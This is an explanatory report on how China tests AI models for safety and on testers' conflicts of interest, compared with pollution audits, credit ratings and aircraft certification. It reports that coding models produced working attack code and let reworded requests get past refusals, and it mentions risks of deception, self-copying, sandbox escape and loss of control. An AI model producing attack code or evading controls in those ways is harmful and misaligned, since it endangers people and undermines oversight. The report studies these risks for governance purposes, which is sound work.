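Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan's natural language processing group released Flames, a Chinese-language benchmark for models' values, in November 2023. They wrote its questions by hand to trick models into bad answers, had people mark the answers in detail, and built a small scoring model so that others could use the benchmark without hiring markers. *Flames* (2023) acknowledges that all the markers came from China, which may limit the range of views. The team measured the scoring model's accuracy on Flames itself, so the scoring model may be less accurate on the longer and more careful answers of later models.

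OpenCompass, the Laboratory's general testing platform, runs many benchmarks on many models. Its *Dataset Statistics* lists datasets for exams, mathematics, programming and medical knowledge. It also lists some labelled as safety tests, such as CivilComments, CrowS-Pairs and CValues, which cover toxic comments, stereotypes and values. These safety sets are a small part of the collection, so an overall ranking on such a platform mainly reflects a model's abilities.

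Tsinghua University's SafetyBench, which *S-Eval* (2024) cites among earlier safety tests, uses multiple-choice questions. A computer marks the answers against a key, which avoids relying on unreliable judges and gives the same score each time the marking is repeated. But a model that picks the safe answer from a list may still write an unsafe one when a user asks an open question, so a tester would need both formats to check for this.

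### Concordia's monitor of extreme risks

Concordia AI, which publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter, is an independent research group and not part of a university. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks four dangers that the filing rules leave out: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The platform's first report covered models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the platform as the first in China to concentrate on catastrophic risks.

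Concordia set it up because developers' own tests follow no common standard and outside tests rarely track changes over time. Its reports give a risk index for each of the four dangers, so readers can compare one period with the next. The first report found that risks in all four had risen sharply over the previous year.

Later results are mixed. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced the first-quarter report, in which safeguards against misuse had improved but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and reported in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

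These indices use Concordia's own scale, and a threefold rise on it doesn't mean that a catastrophe has become three times as likely. An index can also rise because models have become more capable, even if developers have not weakened any safeguards. If version 2.0 uses different tests from version 1, part of any change between the two may come from the tests.

### When a benchmark grows old

Many research groups publish a benchmark once and then stop updating it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, checked three Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025 for *Abandoned?*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He found that the team behind Flames had last updated its code page in December 2023, and that the OpenCompass ranking still showed results from then. SuperCLUE, a leading Chinese benchmarking group, had released a safety test in September 2023 and last added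 models to it in January 2024, though it updated its other rankings about once a week. Only CAICT's tests still appeared every quarter.

Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh, because he might have missed some updates and developers can run the old tests themselves. SuperCLUE had also released a separate security benchmark in December 2024 with the police ministry's Third Research Institute.

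Recent activity is also uneven. Fudan's team has extended JADE to image generators, but SourcePulse's summary from early 2026 put the last change to the public files about three months earlier. The Tongji study still used the Fudan and CESI suite in 2026, although the suite dates from 2024, before the current national standard. A provider that follows that standard's advice would have updated its test bank about two dozen times since then. Concordia is the clearest exception, with new results in May and August 2026.

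Academic incentives probably explain some of this. Researchers can publish a new benchmark as a conference paper, but usually not a fifth round of results from an old one. Each round of testing also requires money for access to new models and for people to check the judges.

A test's age matters more once its questions are public, because developers can train on them. Suppose a provider copied 800 of the 2,000 questions in its test bank from a published suite, and the developer has trained the model on those 800. The model answers all 800 safely but only 85 per cent of the other 1,200, so its overall score is (800 + 1,020) ÷ 2,000, or 91 per cent. It passes the official test, although real users will mostly ask questions it has never seen.

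A research group can reduce this problem by keeping some questions secret, but outsiders then can't check whether those questions are fair. JADE partly avoids this trade-off because its rules can reword questions that a developer has already seen. The rules change a question's grammar but not its topic, so if the seed questions never mention a certain kind of fraud, the rewritten ones won't either.

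### What outsiders can't reach

Researchers can usually access a closed model only through its public service. When a foreign chatbot refuses a question in the Tongji study, the refusal may therefore come from the model or from a filter around it. The official pass mark applies to the model without the filter, so the Tongji scores only roughly indicate whether closed models would meet it.

A university can test a model for dangerous abilities before release only if the developer invites it, and the developer can set conditions, such as approving the report before publication. After release, the university can't tell whether the developer has changed the model without notice since the test, which makes the result harder to repeat.

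Researchers cannot force a company to respond to their findings. If Fudan researchers found that a popular chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, they could publish the finding or inform the authorities, but only the regulator could order the company to correct the model. Publicity may be enough when the company cares about its reputation, but the developer of a small, little-known app can ignore a paper that its users will never read.

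### Shanghai AI Laboratory as builder, tester and drafter

Universities and research laboratories don't depend on filing fees, but some build models. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops the InternLM family, Fudan researchers developed the chatbot MOSS, and Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua. JADE's first round of tests included InternLM and MOSS. JADE's web page names the models but gives only the average, lowest and highest score for each group, so the page doesn't show how Fudan's own model did.

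The Laboratory has the widest mix of roles. It co-developed Flames, runs OpenCompass and helped draft TC260's 2024 Basic Requirements. The 2025 standard lists a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center but not the Laboratory under its own name, so the Laboratory's role in the second version is less clear.

It also does some of China's most serious work on extreme risks. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing them, written with Concordia, and an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. The analysis covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception by models, and models that copy themselves. A model that crosses its "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while one that crosses its "red line" should not be developed further until the danger has been dealt with.

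The 2025 AI Frontiers commentary *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls this a significant step forward for Chinese testing, but rates such work in the United States and Britain as far more mature. The Laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. This helps with independence because other researchers can get the same software and try to repeat the tests where the Laboratory has released its questions.

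The Laboratory still has three of the conflicts of interest that affect companies. It judges its own work when it tests InternLM, and it judges competitors when it ranks other open models. Because it helped draft the rules, it also has some stake in whether people think the rules work. The state backs it financially and politically, and wants a strong Chinese AI industry. None of this shows that the Laboratory has distorted a result, but a good score for InternLM would be more convincing if another group had run the test.

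The China AI Safety and Development Association, the new national body for AI safety launched in February 2025, does not yet separate these roles. It is a network of existing institutions that includes the Laboratory, Tsinghua and CAICT. AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff or budget and was not set up to do significant testing of its own, so its members continued to do the testing.

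### Who pays for the research?

*M3-SafetyBench*, by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, presents a Chinese safety benchmark for general use and education. It declares grants from China's national science foundation, its Beijing counterpart, and a research fund that the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence runs with Ant Group. Ant Group is a technology company that has its own models and helped draft both versions of the Basic Requirements. One author also works for a Beijing technology company. Because the paper declares its funding, readers can check how the benchmark treats Ant's models and judge whether the connection matters.

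The Tongji paper by Cui and colleagues names no funder, and neither does JADE's web page. Readers of Concordia's index would want to know whether any of the 15 developers it tests also pays Concordia for other work, since a tester that charges nothing for the test can still lose a client over a poor result.

State science grants free researchers from depending on a developer's fee, but they may affect which questions researchers ask. A professor on such a grant risks little by reporting that a private company's chatbot gives bad medical advice, but would need more courage to publish a study arguing that the official list contains too many political offences. Two of the Tongji lawyers have at least criticised the system in public, in a 2025 *Science* article they co-wrote that called for Chinese AI regulation to become more "transparent, efficient, and workable".

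## What do government-linked laboratories test, and what conflicts do they face?

A government-linked laboratory belongs to a ministry or takes direction from one, but is not the regulator. If it finds a dangerous fault in a chatbot, it can report the fault to officials with power over the company, whereas a university can publish its findings and hope that the company responds. The most active such laboratory in China is CAICT, the research institute under MIIT. Providers can launch a chatbot without taking part in CAICT's tests, which are separate from the CAC's review of filings.

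### How CAICT's test rounds work

CAICT relies on companies to volunteer for its tests. In early 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT manages, gets companies to take part. Jeffrey Ding gives this as one reason CAICT has kept its benchmark going since April 2024.

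In the 2026 round, companies can enter chatbots, coding models, the platforms on which they develop models, AI smartphones, and agents that automate security work. Another test measures how much programming an AI system does on its own. The tests of security agents and independent programming seem to measure usefulness as much as safety, which the broad term *anquan* allows.

A company that expects its model to do badly can choose not to enter it for certification. Suppose that of 100 models on the market, 40 enter and 25 earn a certificate. Of the 75 without one, 60 never entered and 15 failed. A customer who assumed that an uncertified model had failed would be right only one time in five, so failing does a company little harm.

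CAICT also omits names from most of the results it reports. More companies will enter if a bad result stays private, and a list of the weakest models would help attackers. But customers can't avoid a model they can't identify, and its developer feels no public pressure to fix it. CAICT could give a company 90 days to correct a fault, then publish its name with the original and retest results. Security researchers often handle software vulnerabilities similarly.

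### Fifteen coding models

CAICT's most informative published test covers models that write computer programs. In July 2025 it rated 15 open models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk.

The full results followed in November. AI Safety in China summarises them by type of task.

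| Task | What the user supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | A description in words | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Code to code | A program to rewrite for a malicious purpose | The models resisted 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text | A program to explain | Some errors, with less potential for misuse |

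The models also rejected fewer than 40 per cent of more advanced attacks, in which the tester words the request to avoid a refusal.

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 32.7 per cent chance of success, someone with no expertise would have about an 86 per cent chance of getting at least one working piece of attack code in five tries (1 − 0.673⁵). The true figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again.

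Working code is also not enough for a successful attack. At about the same time, researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions built PACEbench, a test in which a model has to find its way through a network of several computers with real defences. None of the seven models they tried got past defences such as a web application firewall. But in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general use because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

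CAICT's test was worth doing because the filing rules don't require anything like it. But all 15 models were open, so CAICT could download them without asking the companies, and a university with enough computers could have run the same test. The test therefore provides little evidence of what a ministry's institute can find when it uses its official position.

### DeepSeek's hidden reasoning

CAICT and Ant Group jointly tested R1, a DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found that 6 per cent of the reasoning passages involved "sensitive categories". They called this a new type of content risk, which testers would miss if they marked only the final answers.

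How much the 6 per cent matters depends on what was in those passages, because a single percentage for all "sensitive" reasoning combines different problems. If a model works out how to make a poison and then declines to help, a user who can read the reasoning still gets the recipe. Reasoning that recalls a forbidden historical event before the model gives the official account is mainly a problem for censors.

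Ant has models of its own, so it was helping to test a competitor's model. R1's weights are public, so DeepSeek or anyone else could repeat the test to check whether this conflict affected the results, if CAICT and Ant shared their questions and marking rules.

CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200 per cent higher when testers tried to coax it. This finding is harder to use because ChinAI gives neither the model's name nor the starting rate. The rate tripled, which could mean a rise from 1 per cent to 3 or from 20 per cent to 60.

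### What AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 covers, and what CAICT has tested

The 2024 version of CAICT's benchmark was fairly broad and included items on whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the update for the first quarter of 2025 dealt only with hallucination, meaning false statements that a model makes up. All 15 models tested had a hallucination rate above 10 per cent. Ding later corrected his conclusion that the benchmark had shrunk, because he had missed the coding tests.

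On 10 February 2026 CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. It keeps the three original areas (content, resistance to attacks, and applications) and adds three more:

- Frontier safety, which includes deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.
- Safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport.
- The safety of agents and the platforms that run them.

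In principle, this fills much of the gap that the filing rules leave. The first results under it covered a narrower subject, agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse an unsafe or malicious task. The filing test judges an agent by what it writes, so it can miss harmful actions such as deleting a user's files.

The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new areas, and AI Safety in China said it was unclear when CAICT would systematically test the rest and publish the results. The benchmark therefore shows what CAICT thinks testers should look for, but it is not yet evidence that Chinese models have passed, or even taken, a test for loss of control.

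CAICT's priorities may explain the delay. Its November 2025 report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rates loss of control "medium-low" because it considers the risk very severe but unlikely in the near term, though it calls for long-term monitoring. The report does not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president had stressed those dangers in public.

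Ranking dangers this way can go wrong when one is far worse than the others. Suppose a data leak has a 50 per cent chance of happening and would do 1 unit of damage, while loss of control has a 0.1 per cent chance and would do 10,000. The expected damage is 0.5 units for the leak and 10 for loss of control, so the less likely danger should come first. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a low probability alone is a poor reason to put off a test, especially one that takes years to develop.

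### Benchmarks from a second MIIT institute and the police

A second MIIT institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, also wants to test models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that work on the centre's benchmark had begun. The centre said that current frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance and that industry needed a standard testing platform. The first institute had overhauled its own framework five months earlier.

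According to the full article, which the trade association BIIA republished, the new benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Software will send models large numbers of varied or malformed inputs to see what breaks, and people will oversee the process. The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the Basic Requirements, so the centre has probably adopted the official list. If so, the benchmark could make providers' scores comparable, which the filing test doesn't do, but it would miss the same risks.

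The centre is recruiting companies and experts to help build the test. Companies know how people attack their products, and a test written without them might miss the newest methods. But a company that helps write the questions can train its model on them before anyone else sees them. The recruitment notice appeared on a Monday and set a Tuesday deadline. If that meant the next day, few companies could have applied unless they already knew about the project. The centre could limit the participants' advantage by letting companies propose types of attack while its own staff write the final questions and keep some secret.

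The police also have a benchmark, which the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute released with SuperCLUE in December 2024. The partnership combines knowledge of online crime with experience in running rankings. But the institute belongs to a ministry that can investigate the companies being ranked. A developer may therefore find it harder to dispute a low score from the institute than one from a university, even when the developer is right.

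Because there are several official benchmarks, a company can enter the ones that suit it. The students could try both CAICT's certificate and the industrial centre's benchmark, then advertise the better result. To judge that result, a customer would need to know about the other attempt.

### Who writes the next standards

TC260, the standards committee, set up a separate working group for AI safety on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group on emerging technologies had handled AI safety along with other subjects such as quantum computing. The new group's leaders come from five institutions.

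| Post | Person | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Vice-chair | Zhang Zhen | CNCERT |
| Vice-chair | Wei Kai | CAICT |
| Vice-chair | Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute, Ministry of Public Security |
| Vice-chair | Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center |

These people know the subject, and none of them works for a commercial AI company. But Zhou's laboratory builds models, and Wei's and Sheng's institutes have their own benchmarks. If the group writes a standard that resembles CAICT's benchmark, CAICT's tests become more important and companies have more reason to enter them. The group could address this by having members leave the room when it discusses a test that their own institution sells or runs.

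At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore whether countries could recognise each other's test results. Recognition would save developers from repeating tests in every market. It would also require more openness from CAICT, since a foreign agency can hardly recognise a result that doesn't name the model.

Part of the group's job is to propose an overall system of AI safety standards. TC260's priorities for 2026, published in April, are the group's most immediate work:

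- classifying and grading AI applications by risk
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- human-like interactive services
- agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

A guardrail standard could be particularly useful because the filing test largely does not measure guardrails. None of the six priorities is a test for biological or chemical misuse. The work on agents might include loss of control, but a standard for agents could also cover only permissions and data leaks.

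### Why the China AI Safety and Development Association doesn't test models

The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself as China's counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, is closer to "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which describes it more accurately.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, draws on dozens of interviews to explain what the institute does. Its main purpose is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes, and it also advises the government. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua University. Because the institute is a network, the government does not have to choose one member as the national champion, which helps to explain why no single laboratory fills this role.

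The Association's leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the Association's exact relationship with the government. Without a clear legal mandate, the Association has no evident way to make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

One of its members, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is an unlikely safety tester. It is another MIIT body and coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide support services or to represent the development side. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* also notes that development is prominent in the Association's aims, which sets it apart from foreign safety institutes.

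In 2025 the Association reissued a set of voluntary safety commitments that companies had first made through CAICT's industry alliance. The new version put slightly more weight on frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign it, AI Frontiers reports, and faced no consequences. A coalition that cannot compel companies to take part is a weak substitute for a tester with legal powers.

### Promoting and inspecting the same industry

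At a press conference in August 2026, MIIT's vice minister Xin Guobin said that AI had spread through every stage of industrial production, from research to maintenance, and that China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026) also reports that several cities were trying out ethics reviews. For most standards, the ministry's tasks of promoting AI and setting standards for it don't conflict. A common format for sharing data, for example, helps the industry without harming safety.

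A conflict arises when a safety test by CAICT would delay a product that its ministry wants to see in use. CAICT's staff don't need an order to go easy on a model. They know that the ministry wants Chinese AI to succeed, and this can influence how they decide which risks to test this year, how rigorously to test them and which results to publish. Each decision can be reasonable on its own even if all of them favour leniency.

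The shortage of named failures fits this explanation, but it fits others too. CAICT depends on companies to enter its tests, and few might enter the next year if it embarrassed them. Any such pressure has not stopped it from publishing the two high-risk ratings and the 32.7 per cent figure, which reflect poorly on Chinese industry.

AI Frontiers describes the alliance as part of CAICT, so the same organisation collects companies' safety promises, recruits them for tests and carries out the tests. In February 2026, 13 companies signed a set of commitments on agents. If CAICT later found that one of these companies had broken its commitments, it would have to report on a member of its own alliance.

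A laboratory's conflicts of interest matter more when it issues certificates, because companies can use them in advertisements and bids for contracts. A certificate based on a July test describes the model as it was in July. If the company retrains the model in September, the certificate is still on its website, though nobody has tested the new version. The certificate would mislead customers less if it carried the version number, the tests taken, the scores and an expiry date.

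### Public money for completing a filing

Local governments have also created a conflict by tying subsidies to filing. Many schemes accept only companies filing for the first time, and some cap the total paid each year, according to ChinaTalk.

If a city offers ¥500,000 and the students have a 40 per cent chance of getting it, the expected value is ¥200,000, well above the ¥80,000 that the most expensive agent quoted for the paperwork. A filing can then be worth buying for the grant alone, even if the students doubt that anyone will use their chatbot.

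The subsidies also add to the pressure on local officials, who already have reason to want their city's filings to succeed. One part of the city government offers a reward for a decision that another part helps make.

The subsidies are defensible because the safety assessment costs a start-up proportionally far more than it costs Alibaba, and public money can keep small companies from dropping out or cutting corners. But a city could pay for the assessment without rewarding companies for passing. Grants for first-time filers also give a company money when it launches a chatbot but none for retesting it a year later, when the chatbot may have many more users and run on a different model.

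### When the state is the subject of the question

A ministry has a conflict of interest when it tests a chatbot's answers about the Communist Party's record, because the tester's employer is the subject of the question and also decides which answers are acceptable. The ministry has no particular interest in which answer is right when it tests advice on medicines.

In *PRC state centric AI governance weakens protection of rights*, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute often critical of Beijing, collects tests of how Chinese models handle such questions. When asked about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, models refused to answer, evaded the question or repeated the government's position. European assessments also found distorted answers on topics beyond China's domestic politics, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Such answers can still count as safe under the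 official list of risks.

CAICT acknowledges that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, found the same priorities among regulators. It also found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research subject. If so, developers will mostly test what the state asks about. If the state added questions about pathogens, developers would probably soon start testing for those risks too.

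### What only the state can do

Despite these conflicts, some checks may be impossible without the state. During an inspection, the authorities can already demand explanations and technical support from a provider, and a new law could extend this power to unreleased models. Universities cannot insist on seeing a closed model's weights. A state laboratory could also compare a model's answers about nerve agents with information that is too dangerous to give to a private tester.

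The regulator, the CAC, doesn't depend on developers for business either, so it loses no fee or client if it rejects a filing. A ministry's institute is in the same position only if it doesn't charge for its tests or certificates, and even then it may need companies to keep volunteering for tests.

Cost is another argument for public laboratories. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Asia Society that American restrictions on computing power leave Chinese developers with less for testing. They have an obvious interest in blaming the restrictions, and a company that can afford to train a large model can usually afford to test it. But smaller developers often can't afford testing, and a public laboratory with its own computers could help them.

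Some Chinese scholars want the state to go much further. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed giving the State Council legal power to temporarily suspend the development or use of a high-risk AI technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive AI law.

These arguments support giving the state power over access more than letting a ministry run the whole test. The state could order a developer to open an unreleased model to a qualified laboratory that has no duty to promote the industry. CAICT's work so far shows little sign of compulsion. Its coding test used open models, and participation in its regular rounds is voluntary.

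### Expertise without authority

CAICT can rate a model as high risk but can't order the developer to fix it. The CAC can refuse to complete a filing, but the test the filing depends on doesn't measure how well a model writes attack code. Neither the Interim Measures nor the Basic Requirements make a bad CAICT rating a reason for refusal.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China. The people who know most about testing models often lack the power to act on their findings, while those with that power lack the specialists to examine an advanced model.

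Zhang Linghan, head of an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese rules don't require developers of the most advanced models to have people regularly attack the models to find faults. Zhang said the rules rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

People who hold several posts carry some knowledge between the testers and those who write standards. Wei Kai directs CAICT's AI institute and is a vice-chair of TC260's working group, so he can tell those who write standards what his testers have found. When Beijing's city government set up an institute for AI safety and governance in 2024, he became its deputy director, AI Safety in China reported. But this means the same few people build the tests, write the rules and advise the city. Wei helps to run two of the bodies best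 placed to notice any flaw in CAICT's method.

Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have suggested a permanent centre to assess the risks of open models. It would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators, use one set of methods, and sort models by how dangerous they are and how widely they could spread. The centre would combine expertise with authority, but because companies would take part, it would need a rule that no developer votes on its own model or a competitor's.

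Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, explains that the draft export controls of October 2026 would prohibit the export of AI with high success rates at running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. To enforce this, the commerce and science ministries would need someone other than the exporter to measure those rates.

### What followed the State Council meeting of June 2026

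On 29 June 2026, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on AI. The meeting called for better "systems and rules for science and technology ethics, testing, and certification", according to *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy. Trivium took this to mean that Beijing was preparing to control which models developers may release. Caixin's *Business Brief (June 30)* (2026) also mentions strict safety baselines and better testing standards.

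The English account, Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), is more modest. It has one phrase about upholding "the bottom line of AI security" and doesn't mention testing or certification. It gives more space to faster technical breakthroughs, very large computing clusters and rapid commercial use. The difference is probably because the translation is shorter, but it does suggest that the government most wanted foreign readers to hear about technical and commercial progress.

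A statement of this kind sets priorities for ministries but puts no duty on companies. The industrial centre announced its benchmark two weeks later, which may have been a response to the meeting or a project already under way. MIIT's standards and ethics reviews followed in August and TC260's Framework 3.0 in September. The CAC also seems to be considering a wider range of dangers. In September Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI. None of these steps requires a developer to pass an independent test or obtain a certificate before launch.

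The clearest sign of binding rules came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner, said the commission was speeding up legislation to supervise AI from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese news report, lists safety standards and ethical guidance for every stage of a model's life, with regular reviews to remove outdated rules. Companies would get transition periods and, in some industries, a protected space to experiment.

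Rules that start at the development stage would cover models that the Interim Measures exclude, including those a company uses only in-house. But the planner is also responsible for economic growth, so the promoter of the industry would again help write its safety rules. As of that briefing, the legislation was still in preparation. Wang did not name a body to carry out the tests, but he said developers and operators should make safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities public. If that becomes law, CAICT will find it harder to justify leaving the names out of its results.

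## What happens when the tested firm chooses and pays the tester?

If China's planned law makes an outside safety test compulsory, the simplest arrangement would be for each developer to hire and pay its own tester, as companies do with their accountants. Other industries have worked this way for decades, and the best measurement of the results comes from Gujarat, India, where factories hired auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

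### Gujarat's usual arrangement

The High Court of Gujarat set up the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits. Each factory in the scheme had to hire an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The firm measured air and water pollution and sent its report to the factory and the regulator.

The court foresaw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate.

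These safeguards didn't work. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (US$480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were presumably reporting measurements they had never taken.

### What the researchers changed

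The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 as they were. The new system had four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the result.
- Pooled pay: the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported.
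- Repeat checks: engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically ten days later. The colleges could not audit these factories themselves, so they had no clients to win.
- A reward for accuracy, in the second year only: the half of the auditors closest to the repeat checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

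Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of the factories still under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| Share of readings | Old system: auditor | Old system: repeat check | New system: auditor | New system: repeat check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the legal limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
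| Dust from boilers, at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

The first row comes from the study's regression estimates. Under the old system, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by about 29 percentage points. The new system cut this to about 5 points, a fall of roughly 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far too many dust readings just below the limit.

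Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm reported more pollution at factories that could not choose their auditor than at factories that could, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network J-PAL, gives the fall as 28 per cent, a different measure from the article's.

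Only the dirtiest factories cut their pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is probably because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was above ten times the limit.

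### Why nobody knows which change did most

The researchers introduced the first three changes together and added the fourth for the same factories a year later. To separate the effects of the four changes fully, they would have needed a group for each of the 16 possible combinations, which would have left about 30 factories in each group. They judged the sample too small even for a simpler design.

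When the accuracy reward began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. This suggests that the reward helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so another change at the same time could explain the rise. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old system after a recent repeat check, which suggests that checking auditors' work helps too.

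Each part would probably have been weak alone. An auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the client. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work despite the repeat checks. A lottery wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's cost at US$1,300 per factory and its benefit at US$7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that two years may have been too short to see whether the repeat checkers would start to collude with the auditors.

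Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to factories statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now selects the auditor, and the factory still pays for the audit, but at a fixed price. The factory can therefore no longer use its payment to reward a lenient auditor.

India's national audit rules of August 2025 also provide for random selection of auditors. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students in Law and Other Things, objects that an official's findings override the auditor's if the two conflict, and that nobody has to publish the audits. So even if random selection protects auditors from pressure by the factory, the state can still set aside their findings.

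### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the bank or company that issued a bond usually chose and paid the agency that rated it. Many new bonds were backed by pools of mortgages and were too complicated for most investors to assess themselves.

*Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008) covers examinations of Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. According to Investment Executive's *SEC finds shortcomings in credit rating agencies disclosure to investors*, the agencies had struggled with the number and complexity of these products since 2002, and none had comprehensive written procedures for rating them. CFO, a finance magazine, quotes an e-mail in which a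 manager hoped to be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". The SEC's chairman cautioned that linking any one message to a particular problem would take more evidence.

Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies that offer better evidence. Griffin and Tang found that the team monitoring existing ratings at one agency judged complex debt more accurately than the business-minded team that had issued them. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

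The conflict of interest was only part of the problem. Kane (2020), an SEC official, notes that a Senate report also blamed mathematical models built on inadequate data. A more independent agency using the same models would still have made many of the same mistakes.

In 2010 Congress instructed the SEC to set up a system in which issuers of these bonds could not choose the agency for the first rating, unless the SEC found a suitable alternative. The SEC staff's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) compared such a system with two milder reforms and, according to the law firm Orrick, recommended a roundtable as the next step. In 2013 the Gujarat researchers wrote that they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

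### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) even lets aircraft makers' own employees do some certification work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft best, and the agency doesn't have enough specialists to examine every part itself.

Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

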